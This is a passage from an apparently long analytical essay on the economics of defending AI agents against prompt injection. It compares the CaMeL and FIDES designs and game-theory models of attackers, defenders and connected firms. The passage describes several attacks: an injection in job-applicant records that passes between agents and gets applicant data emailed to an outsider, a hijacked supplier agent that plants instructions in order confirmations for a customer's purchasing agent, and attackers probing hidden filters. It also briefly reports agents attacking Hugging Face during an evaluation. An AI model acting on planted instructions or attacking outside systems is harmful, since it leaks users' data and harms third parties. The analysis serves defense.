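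Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The agent has the separate model answer yes or no. A policy can let the agent see that answer, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the details and the software passes them to the calendar tool unread. A thief could add a false meeting, but he could not make the agent send an email. (Costa and colleagues left these yes-or-no answers out of their tests, since few of the test tasks needed them.)

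Both designs block nearly all the attacks in published tests, but both greatly reduce how much work the agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate set of tasks, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 withstood all of those attacks without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed.

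Weaker models do much worse with CaMeL because they have trouble writing the program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, compared with 2,322 without it. But the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4%, and the text they had to process rose from about 28,000 tokens per task to 94,000, partly because they kept repairing programs that would not run. The extra processing would offset some of the money a company saves by using a small model.

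FIDES caused a similar drop in task completion with GPT-4o, an older model. Averaged over four kinds of work, the undefended agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES about 50%. The 8% gain that Costa and colleagues report for FIDES is relative to a simple agent under the same policy checks, which completed about 42%. With the checks on, no real attack succeeded, compared with 152 against the undefended agent. Some of the lost tasks would fail even with a better model. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy exists to prevent.

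Model fees can differ widely too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares the two designs on 17 tasks that an agent performs through the screen, with five tries at each. It reports that the models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, or about 32 cents and $4.47 a task. The difference matters much more for an agent that sorts support tickets than for one that approves large purchases.

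Suppose that the agent in the three-entry-point example completes 80% of its tasks, and that CaMeL lowers this by 13.4 percentage points and cuts the prize to 10. The company then loses about a sixth of the agent's output, which costs less than the 180 for hardening if the full output is worth less than about 1,080. If it is worth more, hardening would be cheaper, provided it really could be bought at a price of 2.

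In one test, a cheaper filter offered a better balance of security and usefulness than either design, but the result probably overstates its protection. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against both an undefended agent and SecAlign 70B, a model specially trained to resist injections. CaMeL lowered the rate to 2.5% but left the agent completing 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that screens outside text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The test probably used the same prepared attacks against every defense, whereas attackers who adapt to the defense have broken most filters.

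CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, and a coordinator had them summarized and wrote the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. An injection in the records reached the notification agent with the summary. That agent's planning model treated it as part of the user's request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Sending outside data separately from instructions closed this gap but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

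Someone also has to write the policies. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) enforces a policy while the model generates its output, and no attack succeeds when the policy is correct. But when Xu and colleagues had each agent's own model write the policy, using a system called Progent, attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. Their alternative, CapLite, uses fixed code to derive the rules from the tool descriptions. It allows a payment or message only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but under attack the agents completed 29% of tasks, compared with 50.2% without a defense. An agent under this rule couldn't pay an invoice unless the user had typed the amount or confirmed it.

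### Using agents for less of the work

A company that finds both hardening and restriction expensive can give its agents fewer jobs. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, *d*. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] · λαθ − *d*.

θ is the AI's capability, and μ is the company's readiness to use it, for example how well it has reorganized its work. Deploying AI at level α brings in (θ + μ)α, and α²/2 is the growing cost of fitting it into more of the business. The chance of a breach is α/(α + *d*), which rises with deployment and falls with security spending *d*. A breach costs λαθ, where λ reflects how badly damage spreads once an attacker is in.

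At any level of deployment, Gordon and Loeb's rule for the last dollar sets the best security spending:

λθα²/(α + *d*)² = 1, which gives *d* = α(√(λθ) − 1).

This holds when λθ is above 1. Otherwise the company spends nothing. With this spending, the chance of a breach is 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Putting both into the profit function leaves

(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2,

which is highest at

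α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

A better model therefore increases both what each unit of deployment earns and the combined cost of breaches and security spending. With λ = 4 and μ = 5, the cost grows faster than earnings at first.

| Capability | Gain per unit deployed | Security cost per unit deployed | Best deployment | Security spending | Profit | Best deployment if access stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
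| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 4.5 | 11 |

Raising capability from 1 to 4 lowers the best deployment from 3 to 2, which Choi calls the deployment paradox. Raising it from 4 to 9 adds 5 to the gain and only 4 to the security cost, so deployment returns to 3. Deployment is lowest where capability equals λ, and there is no paradox if λ is 1 or less. Profit falls and rises with deployment, so a company with a model of capability 1 should refuse even a free upgrade to anything below 9.

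The paradox arises because θ appears in the damage from a breach as well as in the gains. Choi reasons that companies get more out of capable AI by giving it more data, connections and freedom to act, and that their controls haven't kept up. But a company doesn't have to expand access as capability rises. If access stays fixed, the damage term is λα and the best deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√λ, which rises from 3 to 6 and then to 11 in the last column of the table. If access grows only with the square root of capability, the best deployment in this example still rises, from 3 to about 4.3 and then 8.1, so the paradox disappears over this range.

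The evidence that access and capability grow together is weak. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organizations gave agents more privileges than necessary, 79% said agents created access routes that were hard to monitor, and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently. These figures describe agents at one moment, and organizations might give too much access to simple and capable agents alike, in which case capability would add nothing to the damage. Choi also cites IBM's finding that 97% of organizations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls for AI, but without the rate among organizations that had no incidents, this doesn't show that poor controls caused them. Choi acknowledges that the surveys don't establish the link, and that no existing dataset records how much access companies give AI systems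 of different capability.

Choi's model also leaves out factors that could weaken or strengthen the result. In it, more capable AI is no harder to hijack, although newer Gemini models resisted Google DeepMind's swarm much better, and it doesn't help with defense. On the other hand, Choi's attackers don't seek out the most rewarding target, and if they did, deployment could fall over a wider range of capability. The paradox is a reason to check an agent's access before upgrading its model, but not a forecast that companies will use better models less.

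The survey's 74% bears more directly on the choice between hardening and restriction. Removing access that an agent doesn't need leaves its output unchanged and takes only the time to find that access and switch it off. A company whose agents have such access can therefore reduce what an attacker could gain, with little effort, before deciding what hardening is worth.

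## How do attackers respond to each defense?

An attacker who meets a new defense can give up, try harder or go somewhere else. A company that cuts off access its agent doesn't need makes giving up more likely, because there is less to steal. The choice also depends on the attacker's own costs, which AI tools are lowering.

### Giving up or trying harder

In Varian's model of a contest between defender and attacker, the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit wins. Suppose a unit of effort costs a company $5,000 and a year without a breach is worth $100,000 to it, a ratio of 0.05. A unit of effort costs a thief $4,000 and a breach is worth $20,000 to him, a ratio of 0.2, so the thief gives up. If AI tools cut his cost to $400, his ratio falls to 0.02, below the company's. The company then has to defend itself as hard as it can, and the thief still attacks.

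The curve from the vendor and customer's game shows how much this lowers the company's chance of avoiding a breach. That chance is 1 − e^(−*F*), where *F* is now the company's effort minus the thief's. The company can exert at most 4 units of effort and the thief at most 2.

| | Thief's ratio is 0.2 | Thief's ratio is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's effort | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Thief's effort | 0 | 2.00 |
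| Company's spending | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 5% | 13.5% |

At the old prices, two units of effort would cost the thief $8,000 and raise his chance of getting in from 5% to 37%, which is worth about $6,400 to him. At the new prices, the same two units cost $800 and, even against the company's full effort, raise his chance from 1.8% to 13.5%, which is worth about $2,300. The company could restore the first column by cutting the prize to $2,000, because his ratio would then be 0.2 again.

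Comparing the two ratios is only a rough guide. Varian's rule is based on small changes in effort, but in this example each unit of attack achieves more than the one before, so a large attack can be profitable when a small one isn't. Once the thief's ratio drops below about 0.16, he will attack a company that makes 3 units of effort, although his ratio is still three times the company's. If his ratio is between about 0.06 and 0.16, he attacks when the company makes 3 units and gives up when it makes 4. The company would then prefer to go back to 3, so neither side settles. A company that commits to 4 units in advance avoids this cycle for an extra $5,000.

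### Attacks that wear down the defense

Cheaper effort is not the only thing AI gives an attacker. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker whose AI also makes the existing defense less effective, for example by learning to evade a detector or by flooding the staff who sort alerts. The chance of a breach is

*q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ*ds*)).

Here *q*₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, *d* is the defender's investment, and *s* is how much information the defender's detection systems can use. The attacker's investment raises *h*, the strength of the attacks, and lowers δ, the effect of each unit of defense. The table uses *q*₀ = 20%, *s* = 1, and invented values for the rest.

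| Attacker's use of AI | Breach chance, no AI defense (*d* = 0) | Breach chance, AI defense (*d* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None (*h* = 1, δ = 1) | 20% | 4.8% |
| Stronger attacks only (*h* = 1.5, δ = 1) | 27% | 7.0% |
| Stronger attacks and a weakened defense (*h* = 1.5, δ = 0.5) | 27% | 11% |

The defended company is safer in every row, but the attacker's AI more than doubles its chance of a breach, from 4.8% to 11%, while the undefended company's chance rises only from 20% to 27%. The attacker gains more from weakening a larger defense, so each dollar the company adds gives him a stronger reason to adapt. Even if the company always responds with the best amount of spending, the chance of a breach rises in proportion to the square root of *h*/δ. An attacker whose AI doubles the strength of his attacks and halves the effect of the defense therefore doubles his chance of success.

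Bono shows that this race settles at a single level of spending on each side if, among other things, δ does not fall too fast. A company that starts late reaches the same level but suffers more breaches on the way. Some defenses for agents may not meet the condition on δ. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for example, stopped nearly all fixed injections but almost no adaptive ones.

A company with many entry points has a further problem if the same few analysts have to watch them all. Bono compares how much the attacker's first unit of AI investment raises the chance of a breach with how much the defender's first unit lowers it. The ratio is

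*R* = α*N*^ρ / (δ₀*s*(1 + γ(*N* − 1))),

where *N* is the number of entry points, α measures how much the attacker's first unit strengthens his attacks, and δ₀ is the effect of defense before he adapts. When ρ is 1, the analysts' attention divides evenly among the entry points. γ measures how much a warning at one entry point helps to detect attacks at the others. A ratio below 1 favors the defender. The table assumes that the ratio is 0.5 with one entry point and that ρ is 1.

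| Entry points | No sharing of warnings (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 4.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

A company that gives each of ten departments its own agent and its own monitoring is in the first column. It would do much better if it added any injection that one agent's filter caught to the watch list for the other nine. But the gain depends on attention being scarce. If software does the monitoring and costs little to extend (ρ near 0), extra entry points do no harm even when nobody shares warnings. Bono also leaves out the cost of connecting the systems.

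Attackers can respond to shared warnings by making their attacks simpler. A campaign that passes through several systems leaves traces in each, so good enough sharing makes it unprofitable, and Bono expects attackers to fall back on attacks through one entry point. An attacker seeking a very large prize, such as a government targeting critical infrastructure, would change methods rather than give up. A single email that hijacks an agent is already a simple attack, so shared warnings would probably do little against the first such email and more against copies of it.

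### Finding weaknesses before the attacker does

The defender can also adapt by testing the system and fixing the attacks found. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this is enough. Suppose that *N* different attacks are possible, that each round of testing finds any given unfixed attack with a probability of at least ε, and that every fix works and lasts. Then fixing all of them takes at most *N*/ε rounds on average.

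With 1,000 possible attacks and one picked at random in each round, ε is 1/1,000 and the bound is a million rounds. The true average is about 7,500. The bound is loose because it adds up the waiting times for all the attacks, as if testers had to find one before they could start looking for the next. The company needs far fewer rounds if each fix stops several attacks. If the 1,000 attacks are different wordings of 50 tricks, and each fix stops every wording of one trick, the average falls to about 225 rounds.

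The bound holds only if the list of attacks is fixed, and longer conversations, new tools and new kinds of documents all make new attacks possible. Suppose a company fixes one attack a day and its agent's growing abilities add one a day. The company eventually fixes every attack, but the system is never secure because an attacker can always use one that hasn't been fixed yet.

Fixes may not last, because further training can undo a model's earlier protection, as Majumdar and Chavan point out. But training can also make a model harder to attack. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against attackers that kept improving, which cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 0.2%. However, the attacker in that test could learn from the model's reactions only within a single task.

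Majumdar and Chavan then ask how much testing and repair a company should buy when the attacker is watching. The company moves first. It chooses *m*, the rate at which it finds weaknesses before anyone uses them, and μ, the rate at which it ends a break-in. The attacker sees both and chooses how much effort *a* to put into searching for a weakness. If each unit of effort finds weaknesses at rate *r*, he gets in first with probability

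*ra* / (*ra* + *m*),

and stays in for a time of 1/μ on average. He earns *v* for each unit of time inside and pays *c* for each unit of effort. A small amount of searching earns him *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit of effort, and further searching earns less. He therefore doesn't search at all if

*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*.

A company can reach this point by finding weaknesses faster, ending break-ins faster, or both. If it doesn't reach it, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(*m*μ*c*/(*vr*)).

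In their numerical example, *vr*/*c* is 4, the company already has *m* = 1 and μ = 1, and a break-in costs it 8 per unit of time. Raising *m* by 1 costs 1.5 and raising μ by 1 costs 2.

| What the company buys | *m* | μ | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Spending | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Best amount of discovery alone | 1.78 | 1 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.17 | 3.83 |
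| Best mixture | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1/3 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 3.03 |
| Enough to stop all attacks | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The company's cheapest choice leaves the attacker with a one-in-three chance. Spending on discovery alone leaves the attacker with the same chance, but each break-in lasts longer. The company would pay for full deterrence if discovery cost 1 or less per unit, or if repair cost 0.25 or less. It would spend nothing on either if discovery cost at least 2 and repair at least 6. In between, it pays for one or both and accepts some attacks.

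A better defense can make the attacker try harder. If the company had started with a discovery rate of 0.25 in this example, the attacker would have searched with an effort of 0.75. Raising the rate to 1 would then have increased his effort to 1 but cut his chance of success from 75% to 50%. More attempts after a company improves its testing therefore don't show that the improvement failed.

When attacks get cheaper, the best defense moves from discovery toward repair. In a second example, discovery costs 0.6 per unit and repair 1.2. The company stops all attacks as long as searching costs the attacker at least 0.6 per unit of effort. When that cost falls to 0.125, the company puts all its new money into repair, raising μ to 2.4. Its total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could invest only in discovery.

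This advice depends on the attacker earning more the longer he stays in, as a thief does when he reads a hijacked agent's mail for weeks or keeps using stolen credentials until someone cancels them. It doesn't apply to a thief who has the agent forward a customer list in one message, because he has the whole list before any repair can start. The company has to rely on discovery and on limits to the agent's access against that kind of theft. Majumdar and Chavan chose their figures for illustration and did not estimate them from attacks.

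### Moving to a softer target

In these models, an attacker who gives up disappears. A real attacker may move on to another target, which changes how much firms want to spend on defense. Grossklags and colleagues study this displacement in the weakest-target game, where the attacker always breaks into only the least protected firm.

Suppose two firms would each lose $100,000 if a thief attacked them, and he attacks whichever spends less on defense, or both if they spend the same. No fixed pair of budgets is stable. If both spend $20,000, either can escape by spending one dollar more. If one spends more than the other, it can save money by cutting its budget until it is barely ahead, and the other can then overtake it. Once the budgets get close to $100,000, the firm that is behind does better to spend nothing and take the loss. The firm that is ahead then cuts its budget to almost nothing,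 and the budgets start rising again.

The firms therefore have to randomize, as the company with too few reviewers did. In equilibrium, each picks any amount between $0 and $100,000 with equal likelihood. A firm that spends $30,000 has a 70% chance of being the lower spender, so it expects to lose $70,000 to the thief, for a total cost of $100,000. A firm that spends $80,000 expects to lose $20,000, which gives the same total, so neither firm can gain by choosing a different amount.

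Each firm ends up as badly off as if it had spent nothing and the thief had certainly attacked it. Together they pay $200,000 in defense and losses. If one firm spent nothing and the other a few dollars, the thief would still attack one of them, but they would pay only about $100,000 in total. The waste grows with the number of firms. Ten firms would spend an average of $90,000 each to avoid a loss that only one of them suffers. One firm's spending only sends the thief to another firm, so the group gains nothing from it.

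The waste shrinks if a firm can also protect itself against the damage, for example with backups. Suppose backups cost $60,000 and make a break-in harmless. Each firm's expected cost then falls to $60,000, for a total of $600,000 across ten firms. A planner in charge of all ten would cut the total to about $60,000 by having one firm drop its defenses and buy backups while the others spend very little on defense.

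Few firms would volunteer to be the one that attackers target, so Grossklags and colleagues suggest a honeypot instead, a system that attracts attackers, holds little of value and lets the defenders study their methods. A company with several agents might add a decoy agent that answers email from strangers and can open only fake customer records. The decoy doesn't help against an attacker who emails the same prompt injection to every agent they can find.

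Grossklags and colleagues also consider a version in which protection can save even the weakest firm. At the prices used earlier, with full protection at $15,000, backups at $60,000 and an expected loss of $100,000, every firm protects itself fully, which stops the attacks and prevents any loss. Ten firms together pay $150,000, while a single decoy with backups would cost only $60,000, so firms overspend in this version too.

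In the weakest-target model, firms have no connections to one another. When firms are connected, one firm's protection also helps its partners, because an attack that fails there can't spread to them. In *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016), this benefit is the only effect when attacks strike at random, and the parties invest too little. When an attacker sees everyone's security and chooses where to strike, each party's investment also diverts attacks to the others. In the paper's example with two connected parties, each chooses a 66% chance of being immune, more than the 63% that would be best for the two together.

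Which effect is larger depends on how hard it is for the attacker to target particular parties. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that targeting gets harder the more narrowly he concentrates his attack. For networks in which every party is in the same position, they prove that the parties invest too little in security if targeting is hard enough, and too much if targeting is easy and raising security is expensive enough. A criminal who sends the same injection to thousands of addresses is close to the random case, while one who first finds out which companies have careless agents is closer to the targeted case. AI tools that make this research easy could therefore turn under-investment into over-investment.

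Bono argues that companies spend too much on their own defenses, to avoid being the next target, and too little on pooling warnings with other companies. He supports this with general reasoning about public goods but doesn't derive it from his model.

### Visible and hidden defenses

Car theft provides some of the best evidence on displacement. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the owner can have switched on after a theft so that trackers can find it. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its effect on theft in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, auto theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by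 almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

At most about 2% of car owners had bought the device, but thieves could not tell which cars had it, so they had reason to avoid every car. Ayres and Levitt estimated that other people gained about ten times as much as the buyer did, and buyers who ignore that gain will buy too few devices.

The same device had a very different effect in Mexico. Under a deal with LoJack's Mexican distributor, Ford put the transmitter in every new car of certain models in certain states and advertised which ones had it. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that thefts of the protected models fell by about 55%, but most of the prevented thefts were replaced by thefts of unprotected cars in neighboring states. The increase was especially large for models that Ford sold with LoJack in the state next to them. Thefts did not change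 significantly in distant states or among unprotected cars in the states with LoJack.

The main difference between the two countries was what thieves knew. A steering lock visible through the window resembles the Mexican program, since a thief can skip that car and take the next one. Visible defenses can still do some good overall. *Alarming Behavior*, a dissertation on burglar alarms, estimates how many burglaries alarms divert to homes without them and concludes that alarms are probably still beneficial on balance. Displacement took a different form after British banks switched to PINs, when card fraudsters kept the same victims but changed their method.

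For a single company, these results don't contradict Bier and colleagues' advice to let attackers see its defenses, since a visible defense may shift the theft to another company. If the Mexican pattern holds for agents, the most likely victims are companies that run a similar agent with weaker limits, because the thief can reuse his methods.

Hidden defenses would be better for other organizations, but they may be hard to keep hidden. A car thief can't find out whether a car has LoJack without stealing it, whereas an attacker can send an agent a few harmless injections and see which ones get through. The attacker also risks much less. LoJack could lead police to the thief and to the shop that bought stolen cars, while an outsider whose injection fails usually loses only an email. A hidden filter on some companies' agents would therefore probably protect other companies much less than LoJack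 protected other car owners, unless detection also had consequences for the attacker, such as losing his accounts or being arrested.

Nobody appears to have measured whether defending one agent shifts attacks to other agents or to staff. The closest evidence shows only that attackers could gain by adapting their tactics to each agent. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents against fraudsters' persuasion with and without added prompt injections. On one measure of vulnerability, adding injections raised GPT-5.4's score from 18.1% to 68.8% but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because noticing the injection made Opus more suspicious. The test used preset attacks, so it does not show whether real attackers adapt in this way.

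Attackers seem to match their injections to the target. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that most of the web page injections it examined were aimed at programs that collect data from websites, often to keep them from using the content. Attempts to steal data or issue commands were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which can do more for an attacker. This fits the idea that attackers consider what they stand to gain, but a survey of current injections can't show where attackers went after someone strengthened a defense.

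A vendor could measure how attackers respond to a new defense by running a rollout like the Mexican program. It could switch on the defense for some customers a few months before the rest, announce which ones have it, and count the injection attempts against each group. It would also need figures from other vendors, because attackers might move to those vendors' customers, as the Mexican thieves moved to neighboring states.

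## Why do organizations under-invest when their systems are connected?

Connections between firms can lead them to underspend on defense. A firm that pays to keep attackers out can still be attacked through a partner, so its money buys less protection. Attackers who look for the easiest victim can have the opposite effect, pushing firms to overspend.

A breach can spread between firms through shared credentials, as it did in the Salesloft Drift thefts, or through connected tools. If two firms' agents rely on the same scheduling component, an attacker who alters it can send instructions to both.

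Agents also write to one another. Suppose a stranger's email hijacks a supplier's sales agent, which then hides an instruction in the order confirmations that a customer's purchasing agent reads. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) models a network in which a hijacked agent infects the agents that read its output while still finishing its user's task, so the supplier may notice nothing. Letting the purchasing agent read mail only from trusted senders, as Meta suggests, would not block the confirmations, because the supplier is a trusted sender.

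One firm's agents can harm another firm even when nobody has hijacked them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), this is the first publicly documented case of AI systems autonomously attacking an organization outside the experiment. The incident doesn't show how often hijackings spread.

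### Two firms that can infect each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines. Airlines could screen the bags their own passengers checked in, but they rarely screened bags transferred from other carriers. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

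In their model, each of two firms either pays *c* for protection or goes unprotected. An unprotected firm suffers a breach with probability *p*. It also causes a breach at the other firm with probability *q*, whether or not the other firm has paid for protection. A breach costs *L*, and a second breach adds no further loss. The table gives Firm A's expected cost, with an example in thousands of dollars where *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.3, *L* = 100 and *c* = 35.

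| Firm A | Firm B | A's expected cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Protects | *c* | 35 |
| Does not | Protects | *pL* | 40 |
| Protects | Does not | *c* + *qL* | 65 |
| Does not | Does not | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* | 58 |

If B protects, A should protect when *c* is below *pL*, which is 40 here. If B does not, A should protect when

*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*,

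or 28 here. The second threshold is lower because there is a 30% chance that B's trouble reaches A anyway, and then A's protection has saved nothing.

If protection costs 35, each firm protects only if the other does. In one Nash equilibrium, both firms protect and each loses 35. In the other, neither protects and each expects to lose 58. A firm that protects alone expects to lose 65, so neither wants to go first. A is better off protecting only if it is at least 58% sure that B will.

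The trap depends on the second breach doing no further harm. That is a reasonable assumption for a stolen customer list, since a thief who already has the list gains little by taking it again. But if each breach makes the agent pay a false invoice, the losses add up. Protection then saves A 40 whatever B does, so both firms protect.

The trap also depends on A's protection not stopping infections that come from B. If it stopped a quarter of them, A's expected cost when protecting alone would fall from 65 to 57.5, just below the 58 it faces when neither protects, and A would protect whatever B did. Allowing only trusted senders to write to the agent doesn't stop attacks through a hijacked partner. Taking away the agent's right to make payments protects against both strangers and partners, so a firm has reason to do it even if its partners do nothing.

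### Coordination failure and free-riding

Whether the firms' problem is one of trust or of free-riding depends on what protection costs.

| Cost of protection | What the firms do | What is best for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 28 | Both protect | Both protect |
| 28 to 40 | Both protect or neither does | Both protect |
| 40 to 58 | Neither protects | Both protect |
| Above 58 | Neither protects | Neither protects |

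Between 28 and 40, the problem is a coordination failure. Each firm would pay if it expected the other to pay, and neither is trying to free-ride on the other's spending. A believable promise is enough to get both to pay, because neither firm would want to break it.

Suppose protection costs 50 instead. As in the testing game, each firm does better by not paying, whatever the other does, because protection saves it at most 40. Both end up losing 58. This is the free-riding problem, and trust doesn't solve it, because each firm gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain the other will keep theirs. Only a payment, a penalty or a rule would make both firms keep their promises. The under-investment theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) relies on the same spillover from one party to its neighbors.

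Adding firms can make the coordination problem much worse. Kunreuther and Heal compare a bomb, which can destroy only one plane, with a computer virus, which can damage every machine on a network. The table shows the most a firm would pay for protection if no other firm protected itself, with the same *p*, *q* and *L*.

| Connected firms | Trouble reaches one partner at most | Trouble can reach every partner |
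|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 29.3 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 1.6 |

A hijacked agent that can write to all its firm's partners in an afternoon is closer to the virus. With ten such firms and no protection, each expects to lose about 98. Protection that costs 35 would still be worth buying if every other firm bought it, but a firm would have to be about 95% sure that each of the other nine would.

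### Which firms could bring the rest along

When firms differ, one of them may be able to change what all the others do. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call this tipping. They define a minimal critical coalition as a group of firms that makes protection worthwhile for everyone else by starting to protect, but only if every member of the group takes part.

Suppose a supplier and two retailers run agents that write to one another. Each organization has a 40% chance of being breached directly, and a breach would cost it 100. An unprotected supplier has a 50% chance of infecting each retailer, because the retailers' agents act on its messages all day. An unprotected retailer has a 10% chance of infecting each of the others. Protection costs a retailer 35 and the supplier 45.

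If nobody protects, a retailer would pay at most 40 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18 for protection. If the supplier protects, that limit rises to 40 × 0.9 = 36, so both retailers protect. If one retailer protects first instead, the other retailer's limit rises only to 20, and nobody else protects.

If all three chose at once, the supplier would not protect, because protection costs 45 and would save it only 40. But if nobody protects, it expects to lose 51.4, counting infections from the retailers. If it commits first, the retailers follow and it pays only 45, so it gains from moving first, like the leader in Conitzer's example. The retailers gain far more, because each one's expected cost drops from 73 to 35. Together they could pay the supplier's 45 and still be better off.

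The change can also spread one firm at a time, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. If protection cost the second retailer 37, the supplier's move alone would not persuade it to buy. The first retailer would follow the supplier, and the second would then find protection worth buying.

Heal and Kunreuther prove that when each firm is equally likely to infect any of its partners, a minimal critical coalition consists of the firms that do the most harm to others. Their *Interdependent Security*, which presents a more general version of the model, also shows that the smallest coalition is the cheapest to win over. So the firms to persuade first may not be those with the weakest agents or the most to lose. A small software maker whose agent has access to hundreds of customers' accounts, as Drift's did, could matter more than any of those customers. Identifying such firms requires knowing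 who is connected to whom, and few firms know this beyond their own partners.

If attackers move on to firms that remain unprotected, tipping becomes easier, because each firm that protects also makes the others likelier targets.

### What people do in experiments

In laboratory experiments, players often fail to reach the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game, where Varian expects them to settle. In van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's (1990) experiments, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, simultaneously and without talking. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the players learned only the lowest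 effort.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarizes what happened.

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Large group | 72% chose the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Same group, effort made free | 96% chose the highest effort by round 5 |
| Same group, effort costly again | 84% chose the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Pairs that stayed together | 90% chose the highest effort within 7 rounds |
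| Pairs reshuffled every round | No clear trend |

The players understood the game, since almost all of them chose 7 when it cost them nothing. Crawford attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what the others would do. If each of the others chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays off only when there is at least an even chance that nobody chooses 1. A player in a pair therefore needs to be 50% sure that the other person will choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be 95% sure of each of the other 14. The ten connected firms would need about the same confidence in each other as the players in the group of 15.

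Unlike the students, firms can talk, sign contracts and inspect one another's defenses, and some economists think coordination failures are the exception both in the laboratory and outside it. But the results for pairs suggest that a firm with a few long-standing partners has a much better chance of reaching the good outcome than a firm whose agent exchanges messages with hundreds of strangers' agents.

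Those students faced no attacker, but in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) had 96 students play attackers and defenders. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four targets, and the attacker won 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Neither side got back what it spent. In one version, each side's chance of winning a target equaled its share of the spending there. In the other, whoever spent more on a target won it.

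Suppose each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the tokens spent there, and the attacker's prize is 40. In equilibrium, the attacker spends 3.2 tokens on each of the four targets and the defender spends 16.1 on each. The defender spends five times as much and still loses at least one target about half the time. The students who played attackers didn't follow this strategy. They attacked at most one target more than half the time, and all four less than a quarter of the time. Under the other rule, where the higher spender won the target, attacking at most one was the right strategy, and the students followed it.

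Both sides spent more than the theory predicts, as people usually do in such contests. The single defender, who bore the whole loss, overspent, whereas people who had to rely on one another in the minimum-effort game ended up doing as little as possible. The games differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that under-investment comes from dividing the decision among several parties. Attackers in this experiment tended to attack one target, but attackers who send injections in bulk may not.

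### When some players understand the game

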